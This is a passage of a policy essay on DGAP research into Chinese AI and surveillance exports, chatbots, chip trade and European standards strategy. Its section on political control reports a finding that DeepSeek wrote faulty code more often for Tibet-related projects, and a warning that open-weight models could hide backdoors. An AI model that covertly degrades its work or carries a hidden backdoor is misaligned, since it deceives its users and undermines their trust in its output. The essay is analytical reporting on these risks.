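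In an October 2025 article, Weber develops this idea and revises his response to Pei. He now agrees that intimidation works best in person and that Chinese surveillance is still mostly passive. China has about 700 million cameras, one for every two citizens, but they cannot make arrests. He expects AI agents, drones and robots to take over more of the work that informers and officers do now. If he is right, foreign governments could eventually buy these enforcement systems along with the cameras.

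In March 2025 Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, with Wuyishan and Yichang as the first two cities. The same month, police in a district of Hangzhou presented a humanoid robot that works alongside drones, four-legged robots and driverless cars. Two groups of provinces and cities, together home to over 20 percent of China's population, have begun sharing data across provincial borders.

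The article's more frightening scenes are hypothetical, including a self-driving car that locks its doors and takes a dissident to the police station, and an AI agent that bars protesters from public transport. When it was written, people still set the goals and approved crucial decisions in Lenovo's system, and police robots could identify suspicious behaviour but not arrest anyone. Weber also relied largely on Chinese media reports of product launches, which probably overstate what the systems can do.

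Weber doubts that automation will make the Communist Party secure. In November 2024 the authorities abruptly stopped a student craze for cycling from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng at night. They had been able to watch the rides by camera and drone for weeks, but tens of thousands of cyclists still surprised them. He also thinks police may rely too heavily on systems they do not understand, and that citizens may blame Beijing for local grievances once it can see everything.

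*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, describes a more basic problem with prediction. Any system that predicts who will cause trouble needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose it scans ten million people and wrongly flags one in a thousand. The police then have ten thousand harmless people to question, and the questioning will turn some of them into opponents. With a higher threshold, the police would miss real organisers. More cameras do not remove this trade-off, though better predictions could reduce it. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) likewise disputes the common assumption that AI favours autocracies because they can use it without oversight.

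### Chatbots

Weber's newer work is about AI products that people and companies choose for themselves. For his July 2026 study of chatbots, he counted downloads of selected apps from Google's app store from each app's launch to the end of April 2026. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *America Leads, China Is Catching Up, Europe Is Falling Behind* reports that users had downloaded the American apps 1.35 billion times, the Chinese apps 205 million times and Vibe, from the French company Mistral, 1.26 million times.

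China's share was about 13 percent overall but much higher in some countries: 47 percent in the Philippines, 38 percent in Indonesia and Peru, and 30 percent in Mexico. Chinese apps were ahead of American ones in Russia and Belarus, where services such as ChatGPT are restricted or unavailable.

The most popular Chinese chatbot was Dola, with 144 million downloads compared with DeepSeek's 58 million. ByteDance, which owns both Dola and TikTok, promoted the chatbot heavily on TikTok and ran more than 400 different advertisements in Mexico in October 2025. This looks more like ordinary commercial expansion than the state-financed sale of cameras.

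Downloads are a rough measure of influence because they leave out iPhones and include people who tried an app once. Excitement about DeepSeek in early 2025 also faded quickly, which suggests that users can leave a chatbot far more easily than a city can replace its cameras. Lock-in is more likely when a company builds its own software or procedures around one model.

### Chips and computers

Weber and Laha studied the hardware, using Chinese customs records for 2021 to 2025 on computers, computer parts, processing chips and memory chips. China's worldwide exports of these goods rose from 1.17 trillion to 1.603 trillion yuan (206.5 billion euros). Weber and Laha report growth of 43.5 percent, but their totals give about 37 percent. Part of the rise reflects higher prices, since the number of units grew more slowly than their value. China still imported far more of this hardware than it exported.

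Of the 17 countries they examined, these were the largest buyers in 2025:

| Destination | Chinese exports, billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Vietnam | 205 |
| Malaysia | 97 |
| United States | 54 |
| India | 53 |

Weber and Laha conclude that Vietnam and Malaysia are probably already in China's technological sphere of influence, but their data support a narrower conclusion. They explain that both countries are largely transshipment hubs, where goods undergo minor processing before going on to the United States. A chip that passes through a Vietnamese factory gives China a role in Vietnam's export industry, but it doesn't make Vietnamese hospitals or ministries dependent on Chinese computing power.

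The categories are also broad enough to include keyboards and cooling fans, and not all the chips are for AI. Customs records count goods by where they left from, so they include chips that foreign companies make in China. The sample leaves out South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong, and its four largest buyers account for only about a quarter of China's exports in these categories. India is the more interesting result because its imports grew despite tense relations with China, and Weber and Laha think it is unlikely to become another transshipment hub.

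### Chinese models in Europe

DGAP also lists Weber's *China's AI sweeps into Europe*, on the rapid spread of Chinese models there and the concerns it raises about dependence, data security and digital sovereignty. Counting app downloads would miss much of this spread, because many Chinese developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained model so that others can run it on their own computers. A European start-up can therefore build a product on a Chinese model without its customers noticing.

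Most of the available figures on this are global. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* cites a Stanford analysis of model downloads on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8 percent. Lingua Sinica, a publication of the China Media Project, reported that Chinese open-weight models held four of the top five places in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models.

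Low prices are a large part of the appeal of Chinese AI models. MERICS's *China's AI competition strategy* reports that DeepSeek launched its V4 model in April 2026 at a small fraction of its American competitors' prices, and warns that Europe could quickly become dependent on Chinese models to develop its own AI. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, also expect reliance on Chinese models to grow, but urge policymakers to look at how people actually deploy them. That is sensible, since a developer may download a model only to test it.

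### Political control or dependence

Weber believes AI gives an outside power a new kind of influence. Before AI, a state could hide a backdoor in foreign equipment and make it leak data or break down, but the equipment only followed instructions. He says an AI system has more freedom to decide how to serve a political aim.

Weber's main evidence is a finding by the security company CrowdStrike about DeepSeek. He writes that DeepSeek produces faulty code for projects that concern Tibet, while the Friedrich Naumann Foundation more cautiously refers to indications that errors were more frequent in such projects. Weber's explanation is that the Party tells companies to align their models with its values, and where those values are applied then depends on the model. The finding is compatible with that explanation, but political training could also have damaged the code by accident, so the finding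 doesn't establish that anyone in Beijing wanted faulty code.

Skewed answers are easier to demonstrate. *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, from the German think tank cep, cites research in which models systematically followed the party line on China-related topics when they answered in Chinese. cep argues that the bias is in the training data as well as the finished app, so a company can't remove it by running the model on its own servers. Lingua Sinica similarly describes an effort to steer what people believe as well as to delete unwelcome facts.

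The other risks depend a lot on how people use a model. If they use a Chinese company's app, the company can collect their data, change the answers overnight or withdraw the service. If a European firm runs an open-weight model itself, its data can stay in Europe and nobody in China can switch off its copy. But the model is still biased and could still contain a hidden backdoor, which cep considers very hard to detect.

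The firm would also still depend on China for the next version. According to The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*, Chinese officials discussed limiting exports of high-performance models in 2026, including open ones, though the rules might apply only to future models and might never take effect. The clearest case so far of users losing access followed a US restriction on foreigners' use of two of Anthropic's Claude models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, and many more people temporarily lost the service.

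For Europe, the evidence supports concern about dependence and biased answers more than about political control. According to Weber's earlier work, political control requires a state that can watch people and punish them, so the risk is greater where a government already has both powers. A police force with years of unsorted footage and intercepted messages could search them with a cheap open-weight model, overcoming the haphazard use that Weber described in 2025. The local government would hold that control, and Beijing would benefit only indirectly.

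## What the researchers advise Europe to do

In June 2023 Rühlig told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Europe and the United States both have to respond to China's state-led standard-setting, but that too much government involvement could damage the industry-led system that works to their advantage. He gave the example of an American executive order that could have deterred companies from working on standards with Chinese firms under US sanctions. He thinks Washington was right to withdraw it, because otherwise the standards bodies concerned would have lost relevance and the work might have moved elsewhere.

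In general, he advises continuing to cooperate with China on standards as long as Chinese participants follow the existing bodies' rules. If they break those rules, or if China discriminates against foreign companies at home, Europe and the US should jointly raise the matter with Beijing and at the World Trade Organization. He also advises de-risking, but notes that full decoupling would hurt Europe far more than the US.

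### Four types of risk

Rühlig distinguishes risks to supply chains, national security, values and competitiveness. Each calls for different measures, and governments have to weigh every measure against the cost of giving up Chinese technology.

The supply-chain risk is lock-in to standards used in only one region, as in the railway projects. Rühlig therefore wants the EU, the US and the rest of the G7 to require international standards in the infrastructure they finance abroad. A development bank lending for a port, for instance, would write the relevant ISO or IEC standards into the contract. Where no international standard exists, the lenders and local partners would work out a solution that avoids lock-in. The lenders would bear the main cost. Borrowers can still take a Chinese package of loan and construction, so the requirement only works if Western finance is attractive enough to compete.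 Rühlig does not estimate how much money that would take.

The security risk is harder to assess. Whoever develops a technology probably knows its weaknesses best, and a global standard spreads those weaknesses. But standardisation exposes a design to engineers from rival countries, who may find the flaws. Rühlig doesn't decide between these arguments. He proposes a register of standards projects that matter for military or intelligence purposes. The transatlantic partners might run it through NATO's existing standardisation arm. Most standards would not belong in the register, but experts would have to search the work of around 200 bodies in information and communication technology alone to find those that do. A NATO register would also leave out EU members such as Austria and Ireland, and it could make ordinary commercial work look military.

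Rühlig also wants more government experts on the committees, because companies do not take part to defend national security. Governments would have to pay enough to attract engineers whom industry also wants. He suggests that Europe and the US list upcoming vacancies in leadership posts and agree on candidates, which would cost much less.

Standards committees judge proposals on technical and economic merit. Rühlig wants standards bodies to make human rights a criterion too, at least in strategic fields such as AI. They could do this through a voluntary commitment, and the Internet Research Task Force, which studies the internet's long-term development, already has human rights guidelines. An engineer who proposed a facial recognition function might then have to explain how it could be abused. Since many bodies decide by consensus, Chinese members could probably weaken such a commitment before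 it was adopted. Non-profit groups can raise ethical objections more freely than companies can, but few can afford to send an expert to years of meetings, so Rühlig also recommends giving them public money.

Standards affect competitiveness mostly through patent income and the cost of redesigning products when a rival's solution is adopted. Nokia earned 1.65 billion euros from licensing technology in 2017, about 7 percent of its revenue. Rühlig wants Europe and the US to spend more on standards work and on training engineers in it, as Chinese universities already do. Because money is limited, he would give priority to standards that prevent lock-in, matter to several industries, affect national security, raise ethical questions or support regulation. Setting priorities this way seems better than China's practice of rewarding each contribution.

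The 2021 European Chamber report also addressed Beijing and European companies. In it, Rühlig asked China to treat all companies equally in domestic standardisation, adopt international standards without changing them and commit to the civilian use of standards. He advised companies to invest more in standards work and give it a higher status in employees' careers. Jörg Wuttke, the chamber's president at the time, agreed that its members should be investing "a lot more". Their investment matters because companies have to send most of the engineers in an industry-led system.

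### The ETSI reform

The EU had already tested how far it could limit Chinese influence without damaging a standards body. It did so at ETSI, where member companies used to vote on harmonised standards. The European Commission requests these standards to support EU legislation, and according to the news site EUbusiness, they become part of EU law once accepted. Rühlig reports that non-public analyses found that votes were highly concentrated among the 20 largest participating firms, many of them Chinese. Huawei had also led ETSI's cybersecurity committee until shortly before his testimony.

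In December 2022 the EU amended its standardisation regulation to give the votes on harmonised standards to national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. The change affects less than 5 percent of ETSI's work, and companies with a legal presence in Europe can still take part through the national bodies.

American companies objected more than China did. The rule does not single out Chinese firms, so American members also lost their votes on harmonised standards. Critics also feared that the EU would dismantle ETSI's role as an international organisation, which is very important for mobile networks. The US government raised the issue in the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a ministerial forum for coordinating policy. Rühlig replied that the EU was not mainly targeting the Americans, but he took the wider concern seriously. He warned that if Europe shut China out, China might found a rival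 body that could weaken ETSI.

The reform looks like a reasonable compromise because it is narrow. Europe has a good reason to control votes on standards that support its own laws, but extending the rule to the rest of ETSI's work would give Huawei and its American competitors a reason to take their proposals elsewhere.

ECFR's text on technology standards favours even less confrontation. It argues that China has mostly played by the rules and that coordinated voting and attempts to remodel the internet are exceptions. Politically motivated standards also rarely spread, because many companies have to find them useful. ECFR therefore recommends monitoring Chinese participation closely instead of opposing it in general. A permanent EU platform would bring together companies, researchers and civil society, and software would collect public data on new working groups, leadership changes and important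 proposals. Staff would then rank standards by their economic, security and normative impact. The platform could detect a smart-city indicator that Rühlig's security register might miss, but it would need even more people to judge what matters.

### Weber's seven steps

Weber starts from a more pessimistic premise. In his February 2025 report, Weber writes that it is very difficult, if not impossible, to stop technologies outside the military field from crossing borders. He therefore puts most of his effort into limiting the damage and building alternatives. He recommends seven steps to democratic governments and civil society in general, not only in Europe:

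1. Track the spread of Chinese surveillance technology and counter it.
2. Make rules for data from brain devices and immersive headsets, including a ban on real-time police access in democracies.
3. Keep AI systems transparent and control how they combine data.
4. Support technology that protects privacy, such as a digital euro that people could spend offline almost as anonymously as cash.
5. Use export controls to slow China's progress towards quantum computers that can break encryption, and keep backdoors out of democracies' own quantum-proof encryption.
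6. Help civil society move to encryption that resists quantum computers.
7. Take a more active part in international standards bodies.

Tracking Chinese exports is probably the cheapest of these. Several research centres have mapped them, but they keep their data separately and have not updated much of it for some time. Weber wants one central platform that would also track how projects change after the sale. It would need steady funding. He and Laha, for example, left most countries out of their later study of chip exports because they lacked the capacity to examine them. The platform would not stop sales, but journalists and opposition politicians could use it to question them.

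City brains are dangerous because they combine data. A camera image and a payment record may each reveal little, but together they could show who attended a protest and who paid for the banners. Weber wants to limit merging data in ways that allow such sensitive conclusions, and to let people hold a system's developers and users accountable. Democratic governments would have to accept these limits for their own police, which could slow some investigations. Most of the political disagreement would be over which combinations the law should forbid, and Weber does not specify them.

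Activists need post-quantum encryption soon, because governments can store today's messages to decrypt later. Weber notes that organisations usually add it on top of traditional encryption, so that the older layer still offers some protection if someone finds a flaw in the new one. The messaging service Signal adopted this approach early. When Weber wrote, WhatsApp, Gmail and Proton Mail were among the services that had not yet done so. Most activists can't change the encryption in these services, so they depend largely on the companies to do it.

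Weber's example from the standards bodies is a Chinese proposal for digital identity in the metaverse, a shared virtual world that people enter through headsets or screens. The system would link users to their real identity and to details such as their occupation and social media accounts. Weber believes it would standardise surveillance worldwide. The proposal may fail, as New IP did, but critics have to attend the meetings to stop it, and Weber is asking them to do so.

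### Chips, robots and Southeast Asia

Weber's 2026 papers are more about markets than rights. In their July policy brief, Weber and Laha find that Germany and other European countries do not depend excessively on Chinese chip imports, but they worry that Europe may lose other markets and that the countries it hopes to work with instead of China, such as India, Malaysia and Vietnam, are moving closer to Chinese suppliers.

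Weber and Laha give the example of Lumileds, a Dutch company that makes semiconductors for cars. In August 2025 a Malaysian firm and a Chinese chipmaker announced a joint plan to buy it, and only a US refusal on security grounds stopped them. A European company that works with a Malaysian partner may therefore end up dealing with a Chinese one too.

Weber and Laha want European chip policy to cover exports as well as production for Europe's own needs. In Southeast Asia, where Infineon and Bosch already have plants or test facilities, governments would help connect local firms to a European network of suppliers and customers. They also suggest prioritizing regions closer to home, including the Balkans, Eastern Europe and North Africa. They would rather Europe put money into projects soon than spend years writing a complex strategy.

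The brief does not specify how much money or which products. Europe would compete with heavily subsidised companies. Weber and Laha cite an OECD study that found subsidies equal to 8 percent of Chinese chip companies' revenues in 2024, compared with 4 percent for companies in European OECD countries. Malaysia and Vietnam also have little reason to choose a side as long as both buy from them. A European network could give these countries more choice, but it probably wouldn't draw them away from China.

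The Friedrich Naumann Foundation reports that Weber recommends AI alliances with South Korea and Canada to make up for Europe's lack of leading models. He also wants Europe to prepare for "embodied AI", meaning AI that controls robots and machines. Weber thinks Europe has a better chance here than it had with chatbots because its robotics industry is strong. However, a European robot maker could still end up using a Chinese or American model, so Europe would also need the software.

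### Where their advice differs

Both researchers want democracies to send more people to standards bodies, work with like-minded countries and offer poorer countries an alternative to Chinese technology. Rühlig puts more emphasis on keeping China inside common institutions. Weber wants democracies to monitor authoritarian proposals and push back against them, and he supports restricting some technology that China could use to break encryption. They differ partly because of their subjects, since a standard becomes more useful as more countries adopt it, while a surveillance system may do more harm as it spreads.

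Their advice could conflict in practice. Weber and Laha want to tie certain regions closely to European technology, but Rühlig warns that separate technological spheres would weaken supply chains. If European technology exports followed international standards, as Rühlig asks of infrastructure projects, customers could still switch suppliers. Europe would then have less control over those customers, which seems an acceptable tradeoff.

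Rühlig's emphasis has also shifted since 2023. In a 2026 paper for EUISS, he and Garcia-Herrero advocate "leverage-based diplomacy", which uses China's economic weaknesses and dependence on Europe. They describe Europe's leverage as limited but real.

### What Europe had done by December 2026

The European Commission presented its standardisation strategy in February 2022. The strategy provided for a high-level forum, which started work in 2023, and a mechanism for governments and national standards bodies to share information. ECFR found these measures inadequate or not yet in place, and criticised the forum for focusing mainly on the EU itself and lacking foreign-policy experts and civil society. Rühlig had recommended a "foresight dialogue" on standards two months before the strategy was presented, but the Commission had probably written most of the strategy by then.

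Clingendael mainly criticises Europe for being too slow. In its 2025 report, it found that the strategy still lacked key implementation steps, and called the EU's approach fragmented and under-resourced. It wants European experts to get involved before drafting begins, because committees settle a standard's scope and terminology early. Clingendael describes standardisation as a geopolitical contest more readily than ECFR does, but their practical advice is compatible, since experts could use a monitoring platform to see where to get involved early.

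The biggest legal change is still a proposal. In a notice, the European Commission (2025) promised revised rules that would make standard-setting faster and more inclusive and strengthen the EU's international influence, and it presented them on 6 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) adds that standards bodies would have stronger duties to include small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities, and that the EU would coordinate more closely in international bodies.

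These last two points come close to what Rühlig recommended. The proposal also clarifies when the EU may fall back on "common specifications", technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself if a suitable standard is not ready. These specifications would speed up urgent work, but using them often would bring Europe closer to the state involvement Rühlig warned against.

Adach explains in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) that the new law would repeal the existing regulation. The ETSI voting rule is part of that regulation, so it will last only if the new law includes it. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU still have to examine the proposal, and interest groups are trying to change it. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, three organisations representing small businesses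 and builders welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation of small companies.

Cooperation with Washington has gone less well. Rühlig wanted the Trade and Technology Council to endorse particular international standards, as it had done in 2023 for the fast charging of heavy lorries, where China and Japan were developing a competing standard. The council's last known ministerial meeting was in April 2024, and it appears to have been inactive since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Europe can follow some of Rühlig's advice alone or with countries such as Japan and South Korea, but a joint security register would be hard to set up without the United States.

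Governments have done more to restrict Chinese research partners and suppliers. Arcesati (2026) notes in *EU*, a chapter of a report by European think tanks, that the EU has excluded Chinese entities from large parts of Horizon Europe, its research funding programme. National governments also examine Chinese investment in high-tech companies more closely. In July 2024 German mobile operators agreed with the government to remove Huawei and ZTE components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. Britain announced in 2023 that it would remove Chinese-linked cameras from sensitive government sites, though Weber doubted that such late measures would change much.

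Some of these policies resemble what Rühlig and Weber recommended, but none of the documents cited here credits DGAP with them. The Foreign Office funded Weber's AI exports project, which shows that officials want the research, but a law or budget that drew on his recommendations would be stronger evidence of DGAP's influence.
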